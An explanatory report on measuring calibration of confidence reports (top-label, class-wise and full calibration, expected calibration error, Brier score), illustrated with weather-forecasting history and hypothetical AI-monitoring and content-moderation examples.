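# Is It Enough to Calibrate the Chosen Answer? Top-Label Calibration and Confidence Reports in AI Safety Evaluations

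## What a confidence report says, and four meanings of "calibrated"

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives many events a 90% chance is well calibrated if about 90% of them happen. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to AI systems that return an answer and a probability that it is correct. In AI safety work, the answer is often a verdict, such as that a message is harmful, a program contains a backdoor, or an AI agent stayed within its instructions.

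Suppose a company runs a monitoring model over the activity logs of its AI agents, and the model labels one log "safe" with 90% confidence. The report doesn't show how the other 10% is divided among the remaining labels. If nearly all of it is on a harmless configuration file error, the staff can let the agent continue. But if nearly all of it is on deliberate sabotage, a chance of almost one in ten is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate.

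The two situations differ in the list of probabilities over all possible answers. With three answers, the list might be safe 0.90, slip 0.09, sabotage 0.01 in one situation and safe 0.90, slip 0.01, sabotage 0.09 in the other. The entries add up to one because exactly one answer is true. The *reported answer*, or *top label*, is the answer the system gives, normally the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the *confidence*. The other answers, here "slip" and "sabotage", are the *alternatives*. Some systems produce the whole list. Others produce a single number, which the model writes into its reply or the evaluator reads off the model's internal probabilities.

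Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, make the same point using the example of a self-driving car's camera. One classifier assigns an image a probability of 0.9 for "no creature" and 0.1 for "person", while another assigns it 0.9 for "no creature" and 0.1 for "animal". The car should perhaps behave differently in the two cases, but the calibration checks widely used at the time scored both outputs the same because they used only the probability of the predicted class.

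AI safety evaluators want confidence reports because nobody can check every verdict by hand. If the reported confidence is trustworthy, they can accept the high-confidence verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a human reviewer.

### Calibration for a yes-or-no event

The simplest case has two outcomes, rain and no rain. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes an explanation that the UK Met Office once gave of its 80% forecasts. An 80% chance means that rain will fall at a given spot on about 80% of days with conditions like tomorrow's, not that it will fall over 80% of the region or for 80% of the day. If tomorrow stays dry, the forecast was not wrong, since it gave a 20% chance of no rain.

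To check the forecaster one has to collect all the days with an 80% forecast and count the rainy ones, then do the same for 70%, 60% and so on. As a formula, with Y = 1 for rain and h for the forecast probability:

P(Y = 1 | h) = h

The upright bar means "among the cases with". Calibration is therefore a property of a set of reports on some population of cases, and a single report cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. A short run of reports is also weak evidence of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, it will rain on six or fewer of them about 12% of the time.

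Calibration also doesn't measure how much the forecaster knows. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) make the same point about predictors in general in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*. Other measures, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes), penalise such uninformative forecasts.

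### Four definitions and their order

With three or more possible answers, the evaluator has to decide which reports to group together before counting, and four ways of grouping them matter here. In what follows, Y is the true answer, c is the reported answer, h is the confidence in c, p is the whole list, and p(l) is the list's entry for answer l.

*Confidence calibration* piles up all reports with the same confidence, whatever the answer was:

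P(Y = c | h) = h

Of the verdicts the monitor gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. The errors can be any mix of "safe", "slip" and "sabotage" verdicts.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, object that nobody ever receives a confidence without an answer attached to it. A patient who hears that she has disease D with probability 0.6 wants to know about people who heard the same thing, and has no use for an average that includes people with other diagnoses. Their *top-label calibration* accordingly puts the answer behind the bar as well:

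P(Y = c | c, h) = h

Of the logs reported as "safe" with 90% confidence, 90% now really are safe. The company knows how often this verdict fails, but still not what the failures are.

*Class-wise calibration* takes each possible answer by itself, including answers that the system did not report:

P(Y = l | p(l)) = p(l), for every answer l

Calibration can also apply to each answer separately, so that 9% of all logs given a 0.09 probability of sabotage are sabotage. This covers the alternatives to the chosen answer, but the 9% is an average over logs reported as "safe" and logs reported as "slip". Calibrating each answer's probability also doesn't guarantee that sums of those probabilities are calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues describe a classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, but their sum is far off as a probability of "cat or dog". The same problem applies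 to the total probability of several dangerous alternatives.

*Full calibration* piles up only cases with an identical list:

P(Y = l | p) = p(l), for every answer l

Under full calibration, logs with the list safe 0.90, slip 0.01, sabotage 0.09 have those outcomes in those proportions, so the company learns how the other 10% splits between slips and sabotage. But few cases share the same list, so data is scarce. Gupta and Ramdas consider full calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five possible answers.

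Full calibration implies top-label calibration. All reports of "safe" at 90% form a large pile made up of smaller piles, each containing reports with identical lists of probabilities. If 90% of the logs in every small pile are safe, then 90% of the logs in the large pile are safe. By the same reasoning, full calibration implies class-wise calibration, and top-label calibration implies confidence calibration. None of these implications holds in reverse, because a large pile can have the right average while the small piles inside it err in opposite directions. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) proves that these are the only implications among the four.

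Thus neither class-wise nor top-label calibration guarantees the other. Class-wise calibration can fail to deliver top-label calibration only where confidence is one half or lower, because a probability above one half is always the highest in its list. For example, the logs where "safe" has probability 0.90 are the same logs that are reported as safe with confidence 0.90. The counterexample in the survey by Silva Filho and colleagues has a confidence of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.35. Top-label calibration, at any confidence, constrains the probabilities of the unreported answers only through their sum.

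When there are only two possible answers, as is usual in content moderation, full, class-wise and top-label calibration are equivalent, but confidence calibration is strictly weaker, as Resin and colleagues find. Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues mistakenly describe confidence calibration as equivalent to class-wise and full calibration in this case. A moderator that issues "harmful" and "safe" verdicts in equal numbers, all at 90% confidence, is confidence-calibrated if 98% of its "harmful" verdicts and 82% of its "safe" verdicts are correct. The remaining 10% must belong to the other answer, but the actual error rate is 2% for "harmful" verdicts and 18% for "safe" ones.

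### One name for two things

Many papers use "top-label" to mean confidence calibration. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), for instance, defines "top-label confidence calibrated" by grouping on the confidence alone. Gupta and Ramdas use "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition, which is checked separately for each reported answer, and they include a remark distinguishing it from the older usage. The rest of this report uses the term in their sense.

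The other notions also go by what Resin and colleagues call "a perplexing variety of names", and their own paper adds to the stock.

| Notion | Reports in one pile | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Same confidence, any answer | Perfect calibration; top-label calibration (older sense) |
| Top-label calibration | Same answer and same confidence | Class-wise confidence calibration |
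| Class-wise calibration | Same probability for one particular answer | Marginal calibration |
| Full calibration | Same list of probabilities | Canonical, distribution, multiclass or auto-calibration; reliability |

"Perfect calibration" is the most misleading of these terms because it refers to the weakest condition in the table. "Marginal calibration" also has a second meaning. Resin and colleagues use it for the still weaker requirement that the average probability for each answer match how often that answer is true overall.

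### Expected calibration error

Real systems never satisfy these equations exactly, so evaluators measure how far off they are. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the reports into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the reports:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

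The sum runs over the bins b. N is the total number of reports, n(b) is the number of reports in bin b, acc(b) is the share of correct answers in that bin, and conf(b) is the average confidence in that bin.

Suppose 100 reports fall into two bins. The first holds 60 reports with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are correct, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The second holds 40 reports with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are correct, so accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

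The number doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident overall. In the example, the system is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and both gaps add to the total. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy, which here is 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04.

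The choice of bins also affects the result. Merging the two bins into one would cut the ECE from 0.08 to 0.04, because the opposite errors partly cancel before the absolute value is taken. Wide bins therefore tend to hide miscalibration. Very small samples tend to exaggerate it, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. For that reason, Hu (2026) pools the items from seven datasets before computing the main figure in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for content-moderation models.

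Errors can also cancel between answers. Suppose half of the 60 reports in the first bin are "safe" verdicts, with 18 of 30 correct, and half are "sabotage" verdicts, all 30 correct. The "safe" verdicts are then overconfident by 0.30 and the "sabotage" verdicts underconfident by 0.10, which average out to the bin's gap of 0.10. Gupta and Ramdas define a top-label ECE that splits each bin by reported answer before taking gaps. If the second bin has no such imbalance, the total ECE rises from 0.08 to 0.14. They prove that the top-label ECE is never smaller than the ordinary one, since the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values.

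When a paper reports an "ECE" without further comment, it nearly always means the version for confidence calibration, which can leave out a lot. Michael and colleagues, for example, tested eleven language models and asked for a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions, but their ECE uses only the probability of the favoured option. Across all their question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. That is a useful finding about overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities on the other options were any good.

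### Abstention

*Abstention* means declining to answer or, as in Hu's benchmark, passing the case to a human reviewer. The standard rule uses one threshold, which *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) writes as τ. The model answers on its own if its confidence is at least τ and otherwise defers. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model keeps, and *risk* is the share of wrong answers among those. With a threshold of 0.8, the 100 reports above give a coverage of 60% and a risk of 20% (12 in 60), whereas the stated confidence of 0.9 implies a risk of 10%.

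Confidence calibration would have prevented that surprise. If a fraction 1 − h of the answers with confidence h are wrong, then in the long run at most a fraction 1 − τ of the answers at or above the threshold τ are wrong. This bound applies to all retained answers taken together. A team that acts only on the "safe" verdicts needs top-label calibration to get the same bound for those verdicts.

A well-calibrated system may still be of little use for abstention, because the rule also requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. A model that is right 79% of the time and always reports 79% is calibrated, but any threshold keeps either all of its answers or none. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem on 3,957 oversight questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying.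 Committees of three people were right where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been much more accurate than the model alone. The team tested several rules based on confidence, including one that replaces the model's answer with the human answer when confidence falls below a threshold. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling and human-model pairing, the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. Rescaling the confidences to improve calibration did not necessarily help find the errors.

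Some models give such extreme scores that moving the threshold changes few of their verdicts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models, which screen content for harm. The one that outputs only a label has an ECE of 4.3%, which adjusting a single parameter reduces to 1.5%. The one that reasons before its verdict puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. If the operator lets it flag only 1% of harmless items, it keeps about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

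## Evidence from weather forecasting: reliability diagrams and the Brier score

Meteorologists developed most of the tools that AI evaluators now use to check confidence reports. Weather forecasting is well suited to developing such tools because forecasters issue probabilities every day, soon learn the outcomes, and predict the same few kinds of events repeatedly.

In 1906 Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every forecast carry a number showing how much weight the forecaster gave it. Many accounts treat him as the first to deal explicitly with uncertainty in forecasts, although Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, questions this. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on how well people's probabilities match outcomes, gives Cooke's results for 1,951 predictions.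 Of the predictions he marked as almost certain, 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those he gave "normal probability" and 78.7% of those he marked as doubtful. These results show that he could tell safer forecasts from riskier ones, but not whether he was calibrated, because his weights had no percentages attached.

### Building and reading a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* compares forecasters' stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Each point represents a bin of forecasts, grouped by stated probability as for the ECE. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average stated probability, and the vertical axis shows the share of its forecasts for which the event occurred. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal.

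Silva Filho and colleagues draw a reliability diagram from 123 rain forecasts that the American meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. None of the forecasts was below 10%.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
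| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 80–89% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than the forecaster predicted. Here, all the points from 40% upwards lie above it. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading such gaps horizontally, because the forecaster can change the stated probability but not the weather. The forecasts of 40–49% were too low, and raising them to about 53% would have put the point on the diagonal.

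Overconfidence looks different depending on what a reliability diagram plots. If the diagram plots the probability of a fixed event such as rain, an overconfident forecaster's points lie above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones, because the forecasts are too extreme in both directions. Most diagrams for AI systems instead plot confidence in the chosen answer, where overconfidence puts points below the diagonal at every confidence level.

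The number of cases in each bin matters as much as the position of the point. Hallenbeck's 70–79% bin holds seven forecasts, and one fewer rainy day would have lowered the observed share from 86% to 71%, moving the point from well above the diagonal to just below it. In a bin with a single forecast, the observed share can only be 0% or 100%. Even the overall tendency in his table for rain to occur more often than forecast is weak evidence of bias. If each forecast equalled the midpoint of its bin, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect about 31 rainy outcomes among the 52 forecasts of 40% or more. There were 35, and chance alone would produce an excess that large more than one time in ten. A good reliability diagram therefore includes a histogram of the number of forecasts in each bin.

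### What the forecasters' records showed

Later records are much larger. Several that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected show forecasters overstating the chance of rain. Eight Weather Bureau professionals in Salt Lake City did so across most of the probability range in 1,095 forecasts published in 1951, as did forecasters in Seattle and Great Falls, Montana, in 7,188 assessments published in 1974. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this may be a natural form of hedging, since the public is more forgiving when predicted rain doesn't fall than when it rains unexpectedly. Other records show different errors, such as a set of 4,138 rain forecasts from 1962 in which the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high.

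The largest record came from the US Weather Bureau, which collected rain forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. For the period immediately after the forecast, stated probabilities and observed frequencies differed by only 3 percentage points on average. Two periods later, the difference was 5 points. Each figure is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist behind much of this work, attributed the improvement to years of practice with probabilities and to the use of routine forecasts, whereas some earlier studies had used experimental tasks. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) also concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both.

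An experiment on temperature is closer to what evaluators ask of AI systems. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, worked with four experienced forecasters in Denver. Two of them chose one temperature range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's high or low, and a wider one with a 75% chance. Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside these ranges 45% and 73% of the time. The other two gave a best guess and the probability that the temperature would fall within a fixed-width range around it. Over 122 forecasts, they gave the 5°F range a 60% chance on average and the 9°F range an 80% chance, but the temperature fell inside only 46% and 66% of the time. The forecasters who had to attach a confidence to a given answer were therefore overconfident by 14 points on both ranges. With only two people in each group, though, the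 difference may come from the individuals more than the task.

A forecaster's calibration also depends on how one defines the event. In a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters had counted traces of less than a hundredth of an inch as "precipitation". When the analysts counted traces, the six-hour forecasts were well calibrated and the twelve-hour forecasts were too low. When they excluded traces, the six-hour forecasts were too high and the twelve-hour forecasts were well calibrated. An evaluator who checks a model's confidence that a message is "harmful" has the same problem, because the result will change with the human labellers' definition of harm.

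Weather forecasters are also a favourable case. In most of the other tasks that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people were poorly calibrated and usually overconfident. The review found little research on how far training could correct this.

### The forecaster who always states the base rate

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid accepts that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated, but points out that the same would be true of someone who gave the long-term frequency of rain, or *base rate*, every day. The base-rate forecaster's reliability diagram has one point, on the diagonal. The forecasts are useless for deciding when to take an umbrella, because they are the same on wet and dry days. Likewise, if 1% of an AI agent's logs contain sabotage, a monitor that gives every log a 1% chance of sabotage is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone find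 the logs that contain it.

Checking calibration on a subset of days can expose such a forecaster. If rain tends to follow rain, it will rain on more than 30% of the days after a rainy day, and a constant 30% forecast will be too low for those days. Dawid proves a general result for any rule that selects test days using only what the forecaster knew before each day's outcome. A forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must be certain that, over a long enough run, the average forecast on the selected days will match the observed frequency.

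The theorem also covers events that the forecaster picks, such as a new temperature range each day, so it applies to a system that chooses its own answer in each case. "All the logs that the monitor classified as safe" is a legitimate test set because the monitor classifies each log before anyone learns whether it is safe. Top-label calibration is one of many checks that a consistent forecaster should expect to pass. Dawid warns that passing one check doesn't guarantee passing others. A forecaster may adjust the stated probabilities until the overall curve looks right and still be wrong on other selections of days.

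Dawid saw a paradox in this result. A forecaster who fully believed the result would have to dismiss any evidence of miscalibration, however strong, and no sensible forecaster does that. The theorem describes what forecasters must expect given their own beliefs, and only real outcomes can show whether those expectations are right.

### Brier's score

Testing one subset after another has no natural end, so it helps to have a single score that reflects both calibration and knowledge. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau supplied one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that scoring systems tempt forecasters to "hedge" or play the system and announce something other than what they expect. The paper proposes comparing the whole list of probabilities with a list that has 1 for the answer that turned out true and 0 for all the others. For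 a single case, with p(l) for the probability of answer l and y(l) for its entry in the list of outcomes, the score is

Σ (p(l) − y(l))²

where the sum runs over all possible answers. One then averages over the cases. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain of something false scores 2.

With only two outcomes, the two terms in the sum are equal. If the forecast is 70% rain and it rains, the "rain" entry is off by 0.3 and so is the "no rain" entry. Most people now count only one of them, which gives the two-outcome form

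(p − y)²

where p is the probability of the event and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. This version runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly half of Brier's. Before comparing Brier scores from different papers one has to find out which version each of them used.

In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, the best score for any constant forecast, and a constant 20% would have scored 0.44. In the two-outcome form, these scores are 0.095, 0.21 and 0.22. The constant 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated on these ten occasions, but its score is much worse than the skilled forecaster's.

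The Bureau used the score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributes part of the initial criticism to disillusionment, because the scores showed how rarely anyone could predict rain with much certainty.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and announces q. With probability p it rains, and the two-outcome score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it stays dry, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

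p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

as one can check by multiplying out both sides. The forecaster has no influence on p(1 − p) and can only change (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, the best announcement is the honest one. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*.

The same algebra works for each entry in a longer list of possible answers. Under Brier's original formula, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability of every answer, including the unlikely ones.

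Many plausible scores lack this property. Suppose the Bureau had used the absolute difference between q and y instead of its square. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so would expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Announcing 100% would improve the expected score to 0.3, so forecasters would have an incentive to feign certainty. The ECE has a different weakness, since a forecaster can get a perfect value by always announcing the base rate, even if they know much more.

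Propriety removes the incentive to misreport, but it doesn't make the forecaster's beliefs accurate. Some researchers also use the Brier score as a reward when they train language models because it removes that incentive.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A forecaster can't tell from a Brier score alone what to improve. In 1973 Murphy split the score into three parts, and the proof above contains most of the derivation.

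Sort N forecasts into piles so that all forecasts in pile k have the same stated probability f(k). Let n(k) be the number of forecasts in the pile and o(k) the share of them in which the event happened. Then the average score in the pile is o(k)(1 − f(k))² + (1 − o(k))f(k)². This is the expression from the proof, with the observed share in place of the believed probability, so it equals

(f(k) − o(k))² + o(k)(1 − o(k))

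Now average over all the piles, weighting each by its share n(k)/N of the forecasts. The first part becomes the average squared gap between stated and observed frequencies. For the second part, write ō for the overall frequency of the event, which is the weighted average of the o(k). The average of their squares exceeds ō² by the average of (o(k) − ō)². Hence the average of o(k)(1 − o(k)) is ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o(k) − ō)², and the whole score is

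Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

with

reliability = Σ (n(k)/N) × (f(k) − o(k))²

resolution = Σ (n(k)/N) × (o(k) − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

*Reliability* measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite its name. *Resolution* measures how much the outcomes differ from pile to pile, and higher is better. The base-rate forecaster has zero resolution because it has only one pile, in which the observed share is the overall frequency. *Uncertainty* is the score this forecaster would get.

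Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, and the event being forecast is that an answer is correct. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are correct. The observed shares of correct answers are 0.8 and 0.6, and the overall share is 0.72.

Reliability = 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.006

Resolution = 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.72)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.72)² = 0.0096

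Uncertainty = 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016

Brier score = 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198

Calculating the Brier score directly gives the same result. The 48 correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the 12 wrong ones contribute 0.81 each. The 24 correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the 16 wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 0.48 + 9.72 + 3.84 + 5.76 = 19.8, or 0.198 per answer.

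Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that one can also read the parts of the Brier score as differences between scores. Replacing each stated confidence with the observed share of correct answers in its pile changes 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves 0.6 as it is. The Brier score falls from 0.198 to 0.192, and this drop of 0.006 is the reliability term. A system that always said 72% would score 0.2016, which is 0.0096 worse than the recalibrated system, and this difference is the resolution term. In the example, perfect recalibration removes only about 3% of the score. The system's main weakness is that its 0.9 answers are right only a little more often than its 0.6 answers.

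Forecasters also use the term *sharpness* for the tendency of stated probabilities to lie near 0 or 1. Brier observed that forecasts near these extremes are generally the most useful. Anyone can produce sharp forecasts by announcing only 0% and 100%, whereas resolution depends on outcomes. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, sharpness and resolution increase together because the stated probabilities equal the observed frequencies.

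The three parts of the decomposition no longer add up exactly to the Brier score when an evaluator sorts many different confidences into bins, because forecasts within a bin differ from each other. Very small bins cause a worse problem. If 100 answers all had different confidences and each had its own bin, every observed share would be 0 or 1. The "recalibrated" system would then have a perfect score of 0, and the entire Brier score would be attributed to miscalibration.

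Resolution also depends on the benchmark. Siegert examines forecasts of average European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, using a counterpart of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts have a resolution of about 0.079 kelvin when measured against the long-run spread of temperatures, but 0.043 when measured against a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature, which picks up some of the warming trend. An AI evaluator who pools easy and hard datasets must also choose a benchmark. A system can show good resolution merely by being more confident on the easy dataset, and using the accuracy on each dataset as the benchmark would reveal this.

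In rain forecasting, the uncertainty term depends on the climate, so it is the same for all forecasters in the same town. When the forecast is about whether a chosen answer is correct, Lichtenstein and colleagues note that this term reflects how well the person picks the right answer. Two AI systems answering the same questions can therefore have different uncertainty terms, and their Brier scores mix accuracy with the quality of their confidence. The score can also look excellent without skill when the event is rare. For example, the monitor that gives every log a 1% chance of sabotage has a two-outcome Brier score of 0.0099.

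### From whole lists to the chosen answer

Murphy's 1973 decomposition can handle more than two outcomes. In the version that Lichtenstein and colleagues set out, each pile holds forecasts with the same list of probabilities, and the reliability term compares that list with how often each outcome occurred in the pile. The term is zero only if every entry matches, which is full calibration on the sample. Both Brier's score and Murphy's decomposition therefore covered every outcome from the start, including those the forecaster considered less likely.

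Scoring only the chosen answer also long predates neural networks. Cooke's weights in 1906 applied to the forecast he had chosen. In 1958 the psychologists Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and scored only their confidence in the answer they gave. In a 1962 study, Oskamp had people judge from personality profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases, and measured their calibration with the calculation now known as the ECE. Murphy published a version of his decomposition for chosen answers in 1972, a year before the one for whole lists. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that machine-learning authors who adopt the narrower notion don't always realise how much weaker it is.

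Oskamp's results also show the limits of a single calibration number, which can improve by a similar amount whether or not people get better at the task. Among students trained in accuracy, accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, average confidence stayed at 78%, and calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.10. Among students trained in calibration, accuracy stayed at 68%, average confidence fell from 78% to 74%, and calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.11.

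A 1960 experiment by Clarke showed that pooling different answers can hide miscalibration. Five listeners heard one of five words through noise, chose the word they thought they had heard, and rated their confidence. All five seemed well calibrated when Clarke averaged over the words, but they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about easy ones. Clarke grouped the trials by the word played, whereas top-label calibration would group them by the word reported.

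Scoring only the chosen answer makes sense in an ordinary multiple-choice test because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next. How often "B" is correct reflects only how the examiner arranged the options. This reasoning does not apply when labels keep their meaning from case to case, as "rain" does in weather forecasting and "sabotage" does in monitoring.

Suppose a monitor gives each of 100 logs a probability of 0.90 for safe, 0.09 for slip and 0.01 for sabotage, and 90 of the logs turn out to be safe, one a slip and nine sabotage. The monitor's reliability term is zero if only the chosen answer is scored, and 0² + 0.08² + 0.08² = 0.0128 if the whole list is scored. Scoring the whole list therefore reveals the error, but the error adds little to the total. Brier's original score is 0.1946 for this monitor and 0.1818 for one that states the observed frequencies, a difference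 of about 7%, although the first monitor understates the risk of sabotage by a factor of nine. The penalty would be the same if slip and sabotage were swapped, so that the monitor overstated the risk of sabotage by a factor of nine.

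## Mathematical results: which decisions a calibrated answer can support

Understating the risk of sabotage can be far worse for the people who act on a forecast than overstating it by the same amount, although the Brier score penalises both equally. Whether a calibrated answer is good enough therefore depends on how harmful the errors are and what the user can do about them.

Suppose a software company has an AI model screen code changes before they go live. The model labels 1,000 changes "safe" with 90% confidence, and 900 of them are safe. In case A, 90 of the other 100 contain a minor bug and 10 contain a security flaw. In case B, 10 contain a minor bug and 90 contain a security flaw. The company can accept a change or have an engineer review it, which catches any defect. A review costs 3 units, accepting a minor bug costs 2, and accepting a security flaw costs 50.

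| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe changes | 900 | 900 |
| Minor bugs | 90 | 10 |
| Security flaws | 10 | 90 |
| Cost of accepting, per change | (90 × 2 + 10 × 50) / 1,000 = 0.68 | (10 × 2 + 90 × 50) / 1,000 = 4.52 |
| Cost of reviewing, per change | 3 | 3 |
| Cheaper action | Accept | Review |

The reports are identical and top-label calibration is perfect in both cases, but accepting every change is better in case A and reviewing every change is better in case B. Making the wrong choice loses the company 2.32 units per change in case A and 1.52 in case B.

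Suppose the model had stated the whole list of probabilities, with 0.90 for safe, 0.09 for a minor bug and 0.01 for a security flaw. The list is fully calibrated in case A. In case B it understates the risk of a security flaw by a factor of nine, and the expected loss from accepting is more than six times what the list implies. As with the monitor's logs, Brier's original score is only slightly worse in case B.

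Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe an extreme version of the same problem in a self-driving car. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 camera images show no creature and the other 100 show a person. A classifier that always gives "no creature" 0.9 and "person" 0.1 is fully calibrated. A classifier that always gives the 0.1 to "animal" instead is also top-label calibrated, even though it gives "person" no probability in the 100 images that show one.

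### Examples that separate the definitions

A few small examples show how errors can cancel under each of the weaker definitions.

Gupta and Ramdas imagine two equally common types of patient. The predictor tells the first type that they have disease 1 and the second type that they have disease 2, each with confidence 0.6. In fact, 20% of the first type and 100% of the second have the disease named. Overall accuracy is (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6, so confidence calibration is perfect and the ECE is 0. But for each diagnosis, confidence differs from accuracy by 0.4, so the top-label ECE is 0.4. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) had already pointed out, in a footnote to *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, that the common definition ignores which class was predicted.

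With only two possible answers, top-label calibration is equivalent to full calibration. If a moderation model reports "harmful" with confidence h, its probability for "safe" must be 1 − h, so the report determines both probabilities. Cases with the same reported answer and confidence therefore have the same pair of probabilities, and top-label and full calibration group the cases identically. (At exactly 0.5, this requires a fixed rule for breaking ties.) If a share h of the cases in a "harmful" group are in fact harmful, the rest must be safe, so the group can contain only one kind of error.

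Even with two outcomes, pooled confidence calibration is weaker than full calibration, as with the content moderator whose error rates were 2% and 18%. People can easily mistake the two for equivalent because forecasters with two outcomes usually state the probability of one fixed event, such as rain, and calibrating that probability does amount to full calibration. Reporting whichever probability is larger instead groups stated chances of p and 1 − p together. If diseases 1 and 2 are the only possibilities, the two types of patient have a stated 60% and 40% chance of disease 1, but both are grouped at 60% confidence. The pooled check passes even though both stated chances are far too high, since the true rates of disease 1 are 20% and 0%.

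With three possible answers, a classifier can be class-wise calibrated as well and still report wrong probabilities. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show this with a classifier that gives six different lists of probabilities equally often. Each row of the table shows one list.

| Answer 1: stated → actual | Answer 2: stated → actual | Answer 3: stated → actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
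| 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row, and the accuracies also average 0.6. Class-wise calibration holds as well. For example, two rows give answer 1 a probability of 0.1, and answer 1 is true 20% of the time in one and never in the other, which averages to 10%. Every other entry works out the same way. Top-label calibration also holds because, for each answer, the two rows that report it have an average accuracy of 0.6. But full calibration fails in every row, because no row's predicted probabilities match its actual frequencies.

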